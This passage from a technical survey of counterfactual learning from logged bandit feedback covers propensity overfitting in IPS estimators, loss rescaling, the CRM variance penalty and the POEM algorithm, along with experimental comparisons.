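| Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Swaminathan and Joachims's bound for clipped IPS | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Sakhi and colleagues' bound | 0 | 24 | 86 |

The middle column presumably includes runs in which the rule kept the logging policy. None of the bounds chose a policy worse than the logging policy, whereas the two estimates did so in about a tenth of the runs. All 11 bad choices by IPS came from datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. The older bounds were so conservative that they rarely or never found the best candidate. Sakhi and colleagues' bound found it in only one more run than the self-normalised estimate, so its advantage over that estimate is almost entirely that it avoids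 bad choices.

### Held-out data and the choice of settings

Splitting the log seems to be a simpler solution. A team trains a policy on one part and estimates its risk on the other. Because the second part had no influence on the training, the estimate for a single policy is unbiased again.

In practice, though, learners have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the type of model or the strength of a penalty. Teams often train one policy for each setting and keep the one with the best IPS score on the held-out data, called the validation set. If they try 1,000 settings, the winner's validation score is again the best of many noisy estimates, in this case 1,000.

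Saito and Nomura measured the effect in a simulation with ten actions and yes-or-no rewards, using 1,000 log entries for training and 1,000 for validation. Each candidate policy used a model of the rewards, and the settings included how strongly the policy favoured the action with the highest prediction. An automatic search tried 1,000 settings, using earlier scores to decide what to try next. It started with the logging policy and replaced it only when a candidate had a better validation score. They ran the search 25 times for each of three logging policies:

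| Logging policy | Its true average reward | Validation score during the search | True performance of the tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | Rose | Well above the logging policy |
| Moderately good | 0.58 | Rose greatly | Little or no improvement |
| Near-optimal | 0.72 | Rose | Significantly below the logging policy |

The near-optimal policy already earned about 97% of the achievable reward, so no policy could beat it by more than about 3.5%, but the validation scores showed a substantial improvement. A team with only the log would have replaced a good policy with a worse one without noticing.

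A random search found policies with lower validation scores than the adaptive search did, but they performed about as well with the first two logging policies and better with the near-optimal one. Saito and Nomura attribute this to the adaptive search looking for settings similar to those that scored well, so that it more often tries settings whose performance the score greatly overestimates. Doubly robust validation scores led to similar results.

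For a finite number of settings, Saito and Nomura prove that the excess of the winner's score over the best achievable performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the validation set. But they assume that each log entry contributes between 0 and 1 to the score. With IPS, an entry can contribute as much as the largest weight, so their bound on the excess grows with that weight.

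Their remedy scores each candidate by a lower confidence bound and mixes the candidate with the logging policy, which gets a larger share if it keeps beating candidates in statistical tests. With the near-optimal logging policy, mixing improved final performance by 23.6%, but using the lower bound improved it by only 1.6%. One possible reason for the bound's small effect is that it doesn't account for the number of settings tried. They confirmed that the bound fails about as often as intended, but they did so using a policy that the search had not selected.

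The evidence from real data is limited. On 100,000 records from a fashion shop with 240 products, the remedy raised the estimated click rate from 0.5199% to 0.5214% when both methods used IPS scores. This result is an average over five runs, reported without a margin of error.

A guarantee can also account for tuning. Sakhi and colleagues let their training algorithm choose the smoothing parameter from 100 values and apply a union bound over all of them. This adds ln 100, about 4.6, to the numerator of the bound's error term, which shrinks as the training log grows. The algorithm minimises this bound on the training log, so it doesn't need a validation set to choose the parameter.

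## When the lowest estimate belongs to a degenerate policy

IPS assigns a loss of zero to any probability a policy places on actions that weren't logged. If the system showed action 3 to a user, and a new policy gives action 3 a probability of 0.2, the other 0.8 adds nothing to the estimate, however bad the other actions would have been. These errors average out over many logs if the policy is fixed in advance, but a learner chooses its policy after seeing the log, so it can lower the estimate by moving probability on or off the logged actions.

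Which degenerate policy gets the lowest risk estimate depends on where zero lies on the loss scale. A policy that avoids the logged actions gets an estimate of zero, which is the lowest possible if all losses are positive. If all losses are negative, zero is the highest possible estimate, and a policy that copies the logged actions gets the lowest, even where users disliked those actions.

The four-entry log shows both cases. Its losses are −1, −1, 0 and −1, and the later columns of the table add the same number to every loss.

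| Policy | Original losses | 1 added | 2 added | 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (logging policy) | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| Log-copying | −7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | −17.5 |
| Log-avoiding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the three liked actions, change user 3's | −7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −15 |

If we add 1 to every loss, a liked action has a loss of 0 and a disliked one has a loss of 1. The log-avoiding policy then ties with the sensible policy in the last row for the lowest possible estimate. If we add 2 instead, the log-avoiding policy alone has the lowest estimate. The log-copying policy ties with the sensible policy on the original losses and alone has the lowest estimate once every loss is negative, although it repeats the action that user 3 disliked.

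Adding a constant c to every loss raises every policy's true risk by c, so it can't change which policy is best. But it changes the IPS estimate by a different amount for each policy:

IPS after adding c = IPS(π) + c × S(π), with S(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of w_i

S is the mean weight. In the table it is 1 for the uniform policy, 10 for the log-copying policy, 0 for the log-avoiding policy and 7.5 for the last one. When c is large in magnitude, the second term outweighs the first, and the learner in effect picks the policy with the lowest mean weight if c is positive, or the highest if c is negative. A policy that gets the lowest estimate because of how much probability it puts on logged actions is a degenerate minimiser.

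### An example with k inputs and k outputs

The gap between the estimated and true risk can be arbitrarily large. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), give an example in which the inputs and outputs are each numbered from 1 to k. The loss is −2 if the output equals the input and −1 otherwise. The logging policy picks outputs uniformly, so every propensity is 1/k. The learner may use any function from inputs to outputs. The best policy repeats the input and has a true risk of −2.

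Suppose all the inputs in the log are different. A policy that copies every logged output then has a weight of k on each entry, and each loss is at most −1, so

IPS(copying) = (1/n) × sum over i of k × δ_i ≤ −k

When k = 1,000 and each log has 20 entries, about 83% of logs contain no repeated inputs. In those logs, the log-copying policy has an estimated risk of −1,000 or lower. Its true risk is close to −1, because the logging policy drew the copied outputs at random and nearly all of them are wrong.

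Swaminathan and Joachims write that the best policy's estimate concentrates around −2, but this happens only in logs with many more than k entries. In 98% of logs with 20 entries, no entry contains the right output, so the best policy's estimate is 0.

The effect weakens slowly as inputs repeat. If the log contains l distinct inputs, a policy that copies one logged output for each has an estimate of −k × l/n or lower. A log of 100,000 entries would contain each of the 1,000 inputs about 100 times, but the estimate would still be −10 or lower.

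Adding 2 to every loss, so that right outputs have a loss of 0 and wrong ones a loss of 1, produces the opposite failure. If every logged input has some output that the log never pairs with it, a policy can choose those missing outputs and get an estimate of 0. The best policy also gets 0, so IPS can't distinguish it from the many policies that avoid the logged pairs.

Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, meaning that the learner lowers the estimate by driving the mean weight far above or below 1. They distinguish it from loss overfitting, the familiar problem in supervised learning where a flexible model fits chance patterns in the losses. A learner can overfit the propensities even when the losses contain no noise, as in their example. Loss overfitting with full labels is also bounded, because the average training loss can't fall below the lowest possible loss.

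### Copying in translation and in clinical trials

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that if every logged reward is positive, a policy that copies the log by giving every logged output a probability of 1 maximises the IPS estimate. An entry with reward r and propensity p contributes r × π/p to the sum, where π is the new policy's probability of the logged output, so raising π to 1 increases the contribution. If no input occurs twice with different outputs, this doesn't reduce the contribution of any other entry.

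A translation system trained this way would learn to repeat poor translations as long as their scores were above zero. The theorem covers services that randomise their choice as well as those that always show their top translation, where every propensity is 1, so randomising doesn't remove the problem.

Statisticians found the same problem in clinical trials. Outcome-weighted learning, a method from 2012, treats each patient's assigned treatment as a label to predict. It weights each patient by the outcome divided by the probability of the assignment, where outcomes must be nonnegative and higher is better. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, point out that the learned rule therefore tends to repeat the treatments patients received, especially if it comes from a rich class. Those assignments are a poor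 guide because the trial made them at random.

In an extreme case, adding a very large constant to every outcome in a trial with two equally likely treatments makes the patients' weights almost equal. The method then learns to predict which treatment each patient was randomly assigned. *Multi-Label Residual Weighted Learning for Individualized Combination Treatment Rule* (2023) describes a similar sensitivity to shifts in the outcomes when patients receive combinations of treatments.

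### The mean weight as a warning sign

Under full support, a fixed policy's expected weight in any context is

sum over a of π0(a | x) × π(a | x)/π0(a | x) = sum over a of π(a | x) = 1

Swaminathan and Joachims therefore suggest the mean weight as a diagnostic. An analyst can calculate it from the training log without knowing any losses, and if it is far from 1, the risk estimate is probably unreliable.

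How far is too far depends on the length of the log and the smallest propensity. For a fixed policy, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, give the bound

P( |S − 1| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²p²)

where p is the lowest propensity. With 1,000 entries and p = 0.1, a fixed policy's mean weight is more than 0.5 away from 1 in at most about 1.3% of logs. However, a rich class probably contains at least one policy with a large deviation, and minimising IPS can lead the learner straight to it. In the researchers' own experiment, with 50,000 logged image classifications, the standard error of the mean weight was below 0.013. They advise discarding any learned policy whose mean weight there lies outside the range from 0.974 to 1.026.

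Very uneven propensities can produce a low mean weight even when no policy has been learned, as they did when Lefortier and colleagues scored a policy that chose Criteo banners at random. A warning also applies to the estimate and not necessarily to the policy. The sensible policy for the four-entry log may still be good, even though its mean weight is 7.5 and its estimate of −7.5 is impossible.

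A more serious weakness is that a policy can offset avoiding logged actions in some contexts by copying them in others. Suppose a policy gives user 1's logged action a probability of 0.4 and the other three users' logged actions a probability of 0. Its weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean weight is exactly 1. Its IPS estimate on the original losses is −1, the lowest risk any policy could have, although the estimate rests on one user. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes this failure with the example of a hospital where some patients arrive much sicker than others and do worse under any treatment. A learner can improve its estimate by avoiding the treatments logged for these patients, which in effect removes them from the average, but the hospital still has to treat them.

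Requiring a mean weight of 1 in each context would prevent this. But most contexts in a large log occur only once, and there the new policy would have to give the logged action the same probability as the logging policy did, which would leave almost nothing to learn.

Held-out data may not reveal the problem either. As Liu and colleagues note, a policy that avoids the logged actions for sick patients in the training data may do the same for similar patients in the held-out data. Suppose losses are positive and a policy always chooses actions with a propensity of 0.001. About 90% of held-out logs with 100 entries will contain none of its choices, so its estimate on those logs will be 0, the best possible. The estimate is still unbiased because the remaining logs give very high values, but a team usually has only one held-out log.

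### Four conditions, and what happens without each

A learner is exposed to a degenerate minimiser when four conditions hold together:

1. The weights in the training objective depend on the learned policy.
2. Zero is in the wrong place on the loss scale, so that repeating a poor action lowers the estimate or repeating the best action raises it.
3. The policy class can fit each logged context separately.
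4. The log contains only a few of the possible actions for each context.

Learning by regression, as in the direct method, removes the policy-dependent weights because it never multiplies a logged loss by the policy's probabilities. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, explain the advantage by imagining that the logging policy had drawn different actions in the same contexts. The true losses would still minimize the regression error, whereas the policy that minimizes the IPS estimate would usually change with the draw.

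They tested this with 100 contexts, two actions chosen at random and a neural network large enough to fit every entry. They redrew the logged actions 20 times and retrained the network each time. The policies trained on IPS differed widely from one draw to the next, while those based on regression stayed nearly the same. In a second test with 50 new datasets, the regression learner did about as well as one that had the feedback for both actions, while the IPS learner did much worse.

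Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two actions and a policy class that can fit every context. In contexts where the action IPS favors depends on which action was logged, the learner loses on average at least τ times the difference between the two actions' rewards, where τ is the lowest logging probability. With uniform logging, τ is 0.5, so the learner does no better than a coin toss in those contexts. More random logging therefore makes this failure worse, although it usually reduces the variance of IPS. This suggests that reducing variance won't by itself prevent propensity overfitting.

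The same researchers also tested how the position of zero in the reward range affects learning, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A correct label earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting 0.1 gives rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, so only correct labels are worth repeating. Adding 0.1 gives 1.1 and 0.1, so every logged label is worth repeating. The learner lost far more from the missing feedback when 0.1 was added. With 0.1 subtracted, it did about as well as regression on a log from a hand-written logging policy, but regression still did better on a log of uniformly random labels.

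Joachims and colleagues used the same photographs with a loss of 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. With these losses, a policy can lower its IPS estimate by avoiding the logged labels. Their logging policy mislabelled about 49% of the images, and the policy trained on plain IPS did worse.

A single constant works in classification because the best reward is the same in every context. Liu and colleagues give an example where the best reward varies. In half the contexts, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the remaining contexts, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. No single constant works here, because separating good actions from bad would require a zero point between 0 and 1 in the first group and between −5 and −1 in the second. With the rewards unchanged, the learner avoids every logged action that earned −1, although nothing better was available. If there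 are 100 actions, and 50 log entries include one positive reward, the IPS estimate for the resulting policy is 100/50 = 2, while the best achievable average is 0.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that finding the right zero point for each context is generally as hard as predicting the rewards. Even a well-placed zero point adds no information. In the example with 1,000 inputs, adding 1.5 to the losses gives wrong outputs a loss of 0.5, so the learner stops copying them, but it still has 999 other outputs to choose from for each logged input.

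A smaller policy class helps more in that example. Suppose the learner may use only rules that add a fixed number to the input, wrapping around from 1,000 to 1. There are 1,000 such rules, and the best one adds 0. Each rule matches about 100 of the 100,000 log entries. The best rule's estimate averages −2, with a standard error of 0.2, and the others average −1, with a standard error of 0.1, so the learner almost always picks the best rule. With the unrestricted class, the log-copying policy had an estimate of −10 or lower on the same log. Union bounds give guarantees for finite classes, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues stress that such guarantees fail for classes that can fit every context.

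The unrestricted class also works if the log covers enough outputs for each input. With 100 million entries, each of the million input-output pairs would appear about 100 times. Every output would then have a mean weight near 1 for its input, and the learner would find the right output for nearly every input. Real logs rarely have this coverage, because inputs seldom repeat.

### Rescaling the losses

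In their paper on counterfactual risk minimisation, Swaminathan and Joachims recommend moving zero to the worst possible loss. If losses run from a, the best, to b, the worst, the rescaled loss is

δ′ = (δ − b) / (b − a)

which lies between −1 and 0. On a scale from one to five stars, for example, five stars become −1, two stars become −0.25 and one star becomes 0. The subtraction does the work, since the division only changes the units.

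With positive losses, IPS treats missing actions as if they were perfect. The log-avoiding policy also has zero empirical variance, so its estimate looks certain. Rescaling the losses so that the worst is 0 makes missing actions count as the worst possible instead. The log-avoiding policy still gets an estimate of 0, but any policy that repeats a logged action with a better loss than the worst now gets a lower estimate.

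Swaminathan and Joachims express this as an upper bound on the true risk:

R(π) ≤ b + E[ w × (δ − b) ]

The expected value is over the logging policy's choices, and the bound holds even if some actions lack support. According to the paper, no tighter upper bound is possible without further assumptions.

The bound applies on average to a policy fixed in advance, so it doesn't stop a learner from copying the log. Suppose a film service recommended a film with a propensity of 0.1 and the user gave it two stars. Recommending that film again with certainty contributes 10 × −0.25 = −2.5 to the sum. Recommending any other film contributes 0, as if the user were certain to give it one star. The learner therefore repeats the two-star film, even if most films get three stars.

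Repeating a logged film lowers the estimated risk unless the film got one star. Repeating a one-star film leaves the estimate unchanged, as does repeating user 3's disliked action in the original four-entry log. When Swaminathan and Joachims later trained policies on negative losses, the mean weights were above 1 on all four of their datasets, even though the objective included a variance penalty.

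## The variance penalty: derivation, algorithm and results

Even when losses are shifted so that the worst possible loss is zero, a learner can lower its estimated risk by putting large weights on a few logged actions. Counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), which Swaminathan and Joachims proposed in 2015, penalises the uncertainty those weights create. The learner picks the policy with the lowest sum of estimated risk and a multiple of the estimate's standard error.

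### Why equal estimates can deserve different trust

The variance penalty comes from Maurer and Pontil's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), which deals with ordinary learning without importance weights. They raise an objection to their own method: if two decision rules have the same average loss on the data, why reject the one whose losses vary more, when its average could be too high just as easily as too low?

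They answer with an example of two rules. The first always has a loss of exactly 0.5, so its average is never wrong. The second has a loss of 1 slightly more than half the time, say with probability 0.55, and a loss of 0 otherwise, so it is worse. With 100 observations, the second rule's average falls below 0.5 in about 13% of samples, and a learner that compares averages then picks it. If the learner adds 2.5 standard errors to each average, it picks the worse rule in well under 0.1% of samples.

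Maurer and Pontil prove a general version. With the penalty, the learner's excess risk over any chosen competitor depends on that competitor's variance, not on the variance of the other rules. If the best rule has no variance, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to a factor for the size of the class. In their example, the excess risk shrinks no faster than 1/√n when the learner compares only averages.

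The penalty hurts when the better rule has the higher variance. If the second rule had a loss of 1 with probability 0.45, a learner comparing averages would choose it in about 82% of samples, but the penalised learner would do so in only about 7%. Maurer and Pontil consider this situation somewhat unnatural, but it is common in off-policy learning. A policy has to differ from the logging policy to improve on it, and the estimate for a policy that differs more usually has higher variance.

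They also ran a simulation with 500 rules, drawing each rule's mean loss and standard deviation independently so that a rule's variability was unrelated to its quality. Over 10,000 repetitions with sample sizes from 10 to 500, the penalty consistently lowered the true risk of the chosen rule. The gain was small compared with the best rules' risk of about 0.25.

### From a confidence bound to a training objective

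Of the two error bounds for IPS given earlier, one uses only the largest possible weight, so it gives every policy the same margin. The other uses the true variance, which nobody can observe. An empirical Bernstein bound replaces the true variance with the sample variance V. For n independent values Z between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − η,

E[Z] ≤ average of Z + √( 2V ln(2/η) / n ) + 7 ln(2/η) / (3(n − 1))

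For the example site that shows article B to 10% of its 1,000 visitors, this gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for the policy that always shows B, compared with 13 from the bound that uses the true variance.

This version covers a single policy fixed in advance. For a whole class of functions f with values between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, every f in the class satisfies

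E[f] ≤ average of f + √( 18 V Q / n ) + 15 Q / (n − 1)

where Q measures the size of the class. Swaminathan and Joachims apply this result to logged feedback by giving each policy the function

f(x, a) = 1 + (δ/M) × min(w, M)

Here M is a cap on the importance weights. With losses between −1 and 0, f lies between 0 and 1. Write u = δ × min(w, M) for an entry's contribution to the clipped IPS estimate. Then u = M(f − 1), so multiplying the inequality by M turns it into a statement about risk, and the variance of u is M² times the variance of f. (The published proof misplaces these factors of M, but the theorem is correct.) Capping a weight can only raise a negative term, so the true risk is at most the expected value of u. Together these steps give the 2015 theorem. If n is at least 16, then with probability at least 1 − η every policy in the class satisfies

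R(π) ≤ average of u + √( 18 Var(u) Q / n ) + 15 M Q / (n − 1)

Q = ln( 10 N / η )

The average of u is the clipped IPS estimate. Var(u) is the sample variance of the n contributions, so anyone with the log can calculate it for any policy. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one the learner picks.

N is a covering number, which measures how many effectively different policies the class contains. On any 2n pairs of contexts and actions, each policy gives a list of values of f. N is the number of lists needed to come within 1/n of every policy's list, for the worst choice of pairs. For a single policy, N is 1. For the classes that Maurer and Pontil consider, N grows polynomially with n, so Q grows slowly and the margin shrinks as the log gets longer. If the class can fit every context separately, N grows exponentially, Q grows at least in proportion to n, and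 the margin never shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for classes flexible enough that a policy can copy an entire log.

Dropping the last term and writing λ for √(18Q) leaves the CRM objective:

CRM(π) = average of u + λ × √( Var(u) / n )

The square root is the standard error of the clipped estimate. With λ = 0, the objective is clipped IPS.

In practice, λ is tuned, because the value in the theorem is very cautious. Even for a single policy and η = 0.05, √(18Q) is about 9.8. For the policy that always shows B, the full bound over 1,000 visits is above 0, the worst possible loss, so it adds no information about the risk. The log would need about 15,000 visits before the bound fell below 0. *Counterfactual Learning of Continuous Stochastic Policies* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar bound for a finite class with much smaller constants, 2 instead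 of 18 and 7/3 instead of 15. For infinite classes, it refers to Maurer and Pontil's result.

### Variance as distance from the logging policy

Under full support, the expected weight is 1 in every context, so the variance of the weights is

Var(w) = E[w²] − 1 = E over x of [ sum over a of π(a | x)² / π0(a | x) ] − 1

Since the probabilities of each policy sum to 1, this is the same as

Var(w) = E over x of [ sum over a of (π(a | x) − π0(a | x))² / π0(a | x) ]

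Statisticians call this quantity the chi-squared divergence of π from π0, here averaged over contexts. It is 0 only if the two policies agree, and a given difference in probability adds more to it when the logging policy rarely chose the action. If π always picks an action that π0 chose with probability p, the divergence is 1/p − 1. Moving a fraction t of the way from π0 to π multiplies the divergence by t² and the standard deviation of the weights by t.

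CRM penalises the variance of the losses times the weights, which is not quite the same thing. With losses between −1 and 0 and no clipping, that variance is at most

1 + Var(w) − R(π)²

so a policy close to the logging policy can't have a large penalty. The two-article site shows the effect. Article A has a click rate of 5% and article B has 15%. The table gives each policy the estimate and standard error it would have on average over 1,000 visits:

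| Share of visitors shown B | Chi-squared divergence | Estimated risk | Standard error | Objective, λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (logging policy) | 0 | −0.060 | 0.008 | −0.045 | −0.037 | −0.030 |
| 55% | 2.25 | −0.105 | 0.021 | −0.062 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| 100% | 9 | −0.150 | 0.038 | −0.073 | −0.035 | 0.004 |

With λ = 2, the policy that always shows B has the lowest objective. With λ = 3, the compromise policy has the lowest, and with λ = 4 the learner keeps the logging policy, even though B's click rate is three times A's. A longer log would shrink all the standard errors and let the learner move further from the logging policy for the same λ.

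A policy can have a low penalty without staying close to the logging policy. The log-avoiding policy has an empirical variance of zero, as London and Sandler (2018) also note in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*.

### How POEM minimises the objective

POEM, short for Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models, is Swaminathan and Joachims's algorithm for CRM. It learns softmax policies, which turn weighted sums of features into probabilities:

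π(a | x) = exp( θ · φ(x, a) ) / Z(x)

The vector φ(x, a) holds the features of the context and action, θ holds the parameters to learn, and Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all actions. In the tests, an action is a set of labels for an item, such as the topics of a document. The vector φ(x, a) contains one copy of the item's features for each assigned label, so the policy in effect makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. This keeps Z(x) practical to compute even with 22 labels, which allow about 4 million actions.

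The objective is not convex in θ, even without the penalty, so an optimiser may stop at a local minimum. The penalty also makes it harder to use fast training methods, which update θ after each small batch of entries. These updates work if the objective is a sum with one term per entry. A standard deviation is not such a sum, because each entry's effect on it depends on the average of the others.

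POEM therefore replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum. Let ū₀ and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation of u at the current parameters. The square root is a concave function, so it lies below its tangent line:

√Var(u) ≤ s₀/2 + Var(u) / (2s₀)

The variance itself contains the term −ū², where ū is the mean of u at the new parameters. This term is also concave, and its tangent gives

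−ū² ≤ ū₀² − 2ū₀ū

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

√Var(u) ≤ A × (sum of u) + B × (sum of u²) + C

with A = −ū₀ / ((n − 1)s₀) and B = 1 / (2(n − 1)s₀). C doesn't depend on the new parameters. The bound touches the true standard deviation at the current parameters, so a step that lowers the bound from there also lowers the standard deviation.

Training then alternates between two steps:

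1. Go through the whole log with the current θ and compute ū₀ and s₀, which fix A and B.
2. Go through the log again in random batches of 100. For each entry, compute the gradient of u, multiply it by the factor below, and move θ in the direction that lowers the objective.

factor = 1 + λ√n × (u − ū₀) / ((n − 1)s₀)

Without the penalty, every entry would have a factor of 1. With it, an entry whose contribution is far below the average has less influence on the next step. Suppose the current policy always shows B. A click on B contributes −10, about eight standard deviations below the mean. With λ = 3, its factor is 0.23, so the click still moves the policy towards B, but more weakly. With λ = 4, the factor is slightly negative, so the click moves the policy away from B.

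The cap M and the penalty strength λ must be set before training. If M is too small, the cap applies to every weight and all policies get the same estimate. If λ is too large, a policy that avoids the logged actions has the lowest objective, 0. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M near the ratio of the largest to the smallest propensity and keeping λ low enough for the logging policy's own objective to be negative. On the two-article site, this limits λ to about 8 for a log of 1,000 visits, so the theorem's value of at least 9.8 would be too high.

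In their experiments, M was the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the logged propensities. They tried seven values of λ, from a millionth of the calibrated value to the full value. They chose among them using the unclipped IPS estimate, which has no variance penalty, on a held-out quarter of the log.

Hard caps can also stall training. Zenati and colleagues point out that an entry whose weight exceeds M has a gradient of zero, so it no longer influences training. If a policy differs so much from the logging policy that every weight exceeds M, a gradient method stops there, even if the policy is bad. They replaced the cap with a curve that keeps rising slowly above M. With M = 10, for example, a weight of 100 counts as about 26 instead of 10. This often led to better policies in their tests, which used continuous actions such as drug doses and advertising bids.

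### Results on four labelled datasets

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained the logging policy on 5% of the labelled data and drew four answers for each training item. They repeated the procedure ten times with different 5% samples. The score is the expected Hamming loss on the test set, which is the average number of labels the policy gets wrong per item.

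| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 6 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Training items | 1,211 | 1,500 | 21,519 | 23,149 |
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| IPS, batch | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM, batch | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| IPS, stochastic | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| POEM, stochastic | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |
| Trained on all labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

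"Batch" means the optimiser used the whole log at each step, and "stochastic" means it used the small batches described above. IPS here is the same objective with the same cap on the weights but with λ = 0, so each pair of rows isolates the effect of the penalty.

POEM beat IPS in all eight comparisons, and each difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed paired t-test. The gains varied widely. On TMC, with batch optimisation, IPS removed 18% of the logging policy's errors and POEM removed 36%. On LYRL, the loss was 0.921 with IPS and 0.918 with POEM, a difference of three wrong labels per thousand documents. POEM's loss was 2% lower than that of IPS on Scene and 3% lower on Yeast.

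The penalty helped most on TMC, possibly because TMC has the most labels and therefore the most possible answers. With the stochastic optimiser, however, the largest relative gain was on Scene, at 25%, because IPS barely improved on the logging policy there.

The choice of optimiser mattered about as much as the penalty did. On Scene, plain IPS scored 1.193 with one optimiser and 1.519 with the other for the same objective. On TMC, POEM's two versions differed by 0.325. Some of the penalty's measured benefit may therefore come from making the objective easier to minimise, in addition to any protection against unreliable estimates. Zenati and colleagues argue that research on CRM has paid too little attention to optimisation. They found that solving a series of easier problems, each with an added term that keeps the parameters near their previous values, often lowered the training objective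 further and in many cases improved test results.

On TMC, a training run of batch POEM took 950 seconds on average, compared with 136 for batch IPS and 276 for stochastic POEM.

A deployed system can give its most probable answer every time instead of drawing one at random, which also avoids computing Z(x). For the policies from stochastic POEM, this lowered the loss from 4.517 to 4.065 on Yeast and from 0.996 to 0.880 on LYRL, and made no difference on Scene.

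### Better and more deterministic logging policies

A better logging policy puts more good answers in the log, but it is also harder to improve on. On the Yeast dataset, Swaminathan and Joachims varied the share of labelled data used to train the logging policy from 1% to 100%. POEM's policy was always at least as good as the logging policy.

They also tested what happens when the logging policy explores less. On LYRL, they multiplied its parameters by a factor α between 0.5 and 32. A larger α leaves the most probable answer unchanged but increases its probability. At 32, the policy was deterministic to within the computer's precision. As long as some randomness remained, POEM improved on both the logging policy and the rule that always gives its most probable answer. The gain was usually larger with more randomness. With α at 16 or above, POEM only matched that rule.

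Swaminathan and Joachims take this as a sign that CRM learns robustly, but a learner that copied the log would get the same result. When the logging policy nearly always gives its most probable answer, the log contains almost no other answers, and with negative losses plain IPS also rewards repeating the logged answers. The reported comparison doesn't include IPS, so the test can't show whether the penalty made a difference.

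### Later comparisons

Lefortier and colleagues' comparison on the Criteo log also favoured POEM, although its interval overlapped with plain IPS's. Other researchers have since tested POEM under different conditions, with mixed results.

London and Sandler compared POEM with their own method, which penalises the distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. They were not neutral judges, but they tuned the penalties for all methods in the same way, by five-fold cross-validation on the log. They trained a logging policy on 1,000 labelled images, used it to draw one label for each remaining training image, and repeated this ten times. The baseline was IPS with a standard penalty on the size of the parameters, which pulls the policy towards uniform choice. The scores are the probability of choosing the correct label on test images:

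| Policy | Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| IPS with parameter-size penalty | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| POEM with parameter-size penalty | 0.805 | 0.349 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, POEM did significantly better than the IPS baseline. It also scored slightly higher than London and Sandler's methods, though that difference was not significant. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, POEM did worse than both the baseline and the logging policy. The two versions of London and Sandler's method beat the logging policy there, with scores of 0.555 and 0.614, so the log contained enough information to improve on it.

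They suggest that the larger number of actions and features made CIFAR-100 harder for the baselines. The starting point probably mattered too, since all the methods began with parameters of zero, which means a nearly uniform choice among 100 classes. London and Sandler's penalty pulls the parameters directly towards those of the logging policy, whereas POEM's penalty guides the search for good policies indirectly, through the variance of its estimates.

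Jeunen and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of this kind, found that POEM's variance penalty had little effect on the click rate in a simulated shop with ten products and a logging policy based on popularity. Their comparison doesn't isolate the penalty as well as the 2015 experiments do, because they did not cap the weights and their method without a penalty maximised a bound on the logarithm of the IPS objective instead of IPS itself. They note that the result might change drastically with more products or a less sensible logging policy, because the estimates would then be more uncertain.

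## Where the variance penalty stops working

The log-avoiding policy has zero variance on the log, so its penalty is zero and it minimizes the CRM objective when λ is too large. Neither of Swaminathan and Joachims's 2015 papers derives the exact threshold for λ, but it follows from the objective in a few lines.

### The threshold for λ

With losses between −1 and 0, the log-avoiding policy has an objective of 0. Another policy beats it only if its own objective is negative, which means

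λ < size of the estimated risk / standard error

The log-avoiding policy minimizes the penalized risk once λ exceeds the largest such ratio in the policy class. The table shows this for the four-entry log, where every user except user 3 liked the logged action.

| Policy | Estimated risk | Standard error | Objective, λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (logging policy) | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
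| Log-copying | −7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Keep the three liked actions, change user 3's | −7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Log-avoiding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below λ = 3, the log-copying policy and the sensible policy in the third row tie for the lowest objective. Above 3, the log-avoiding policy has the lowest objective. No value of λ gives the sensible policy a lower objective than both degenerate policies.

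No policy has a ratio above 3 on this log. With yes-or-no feedback, k liked entries and n entries in total, the ratio is at most

√( k(n − 1) / (n − k) )

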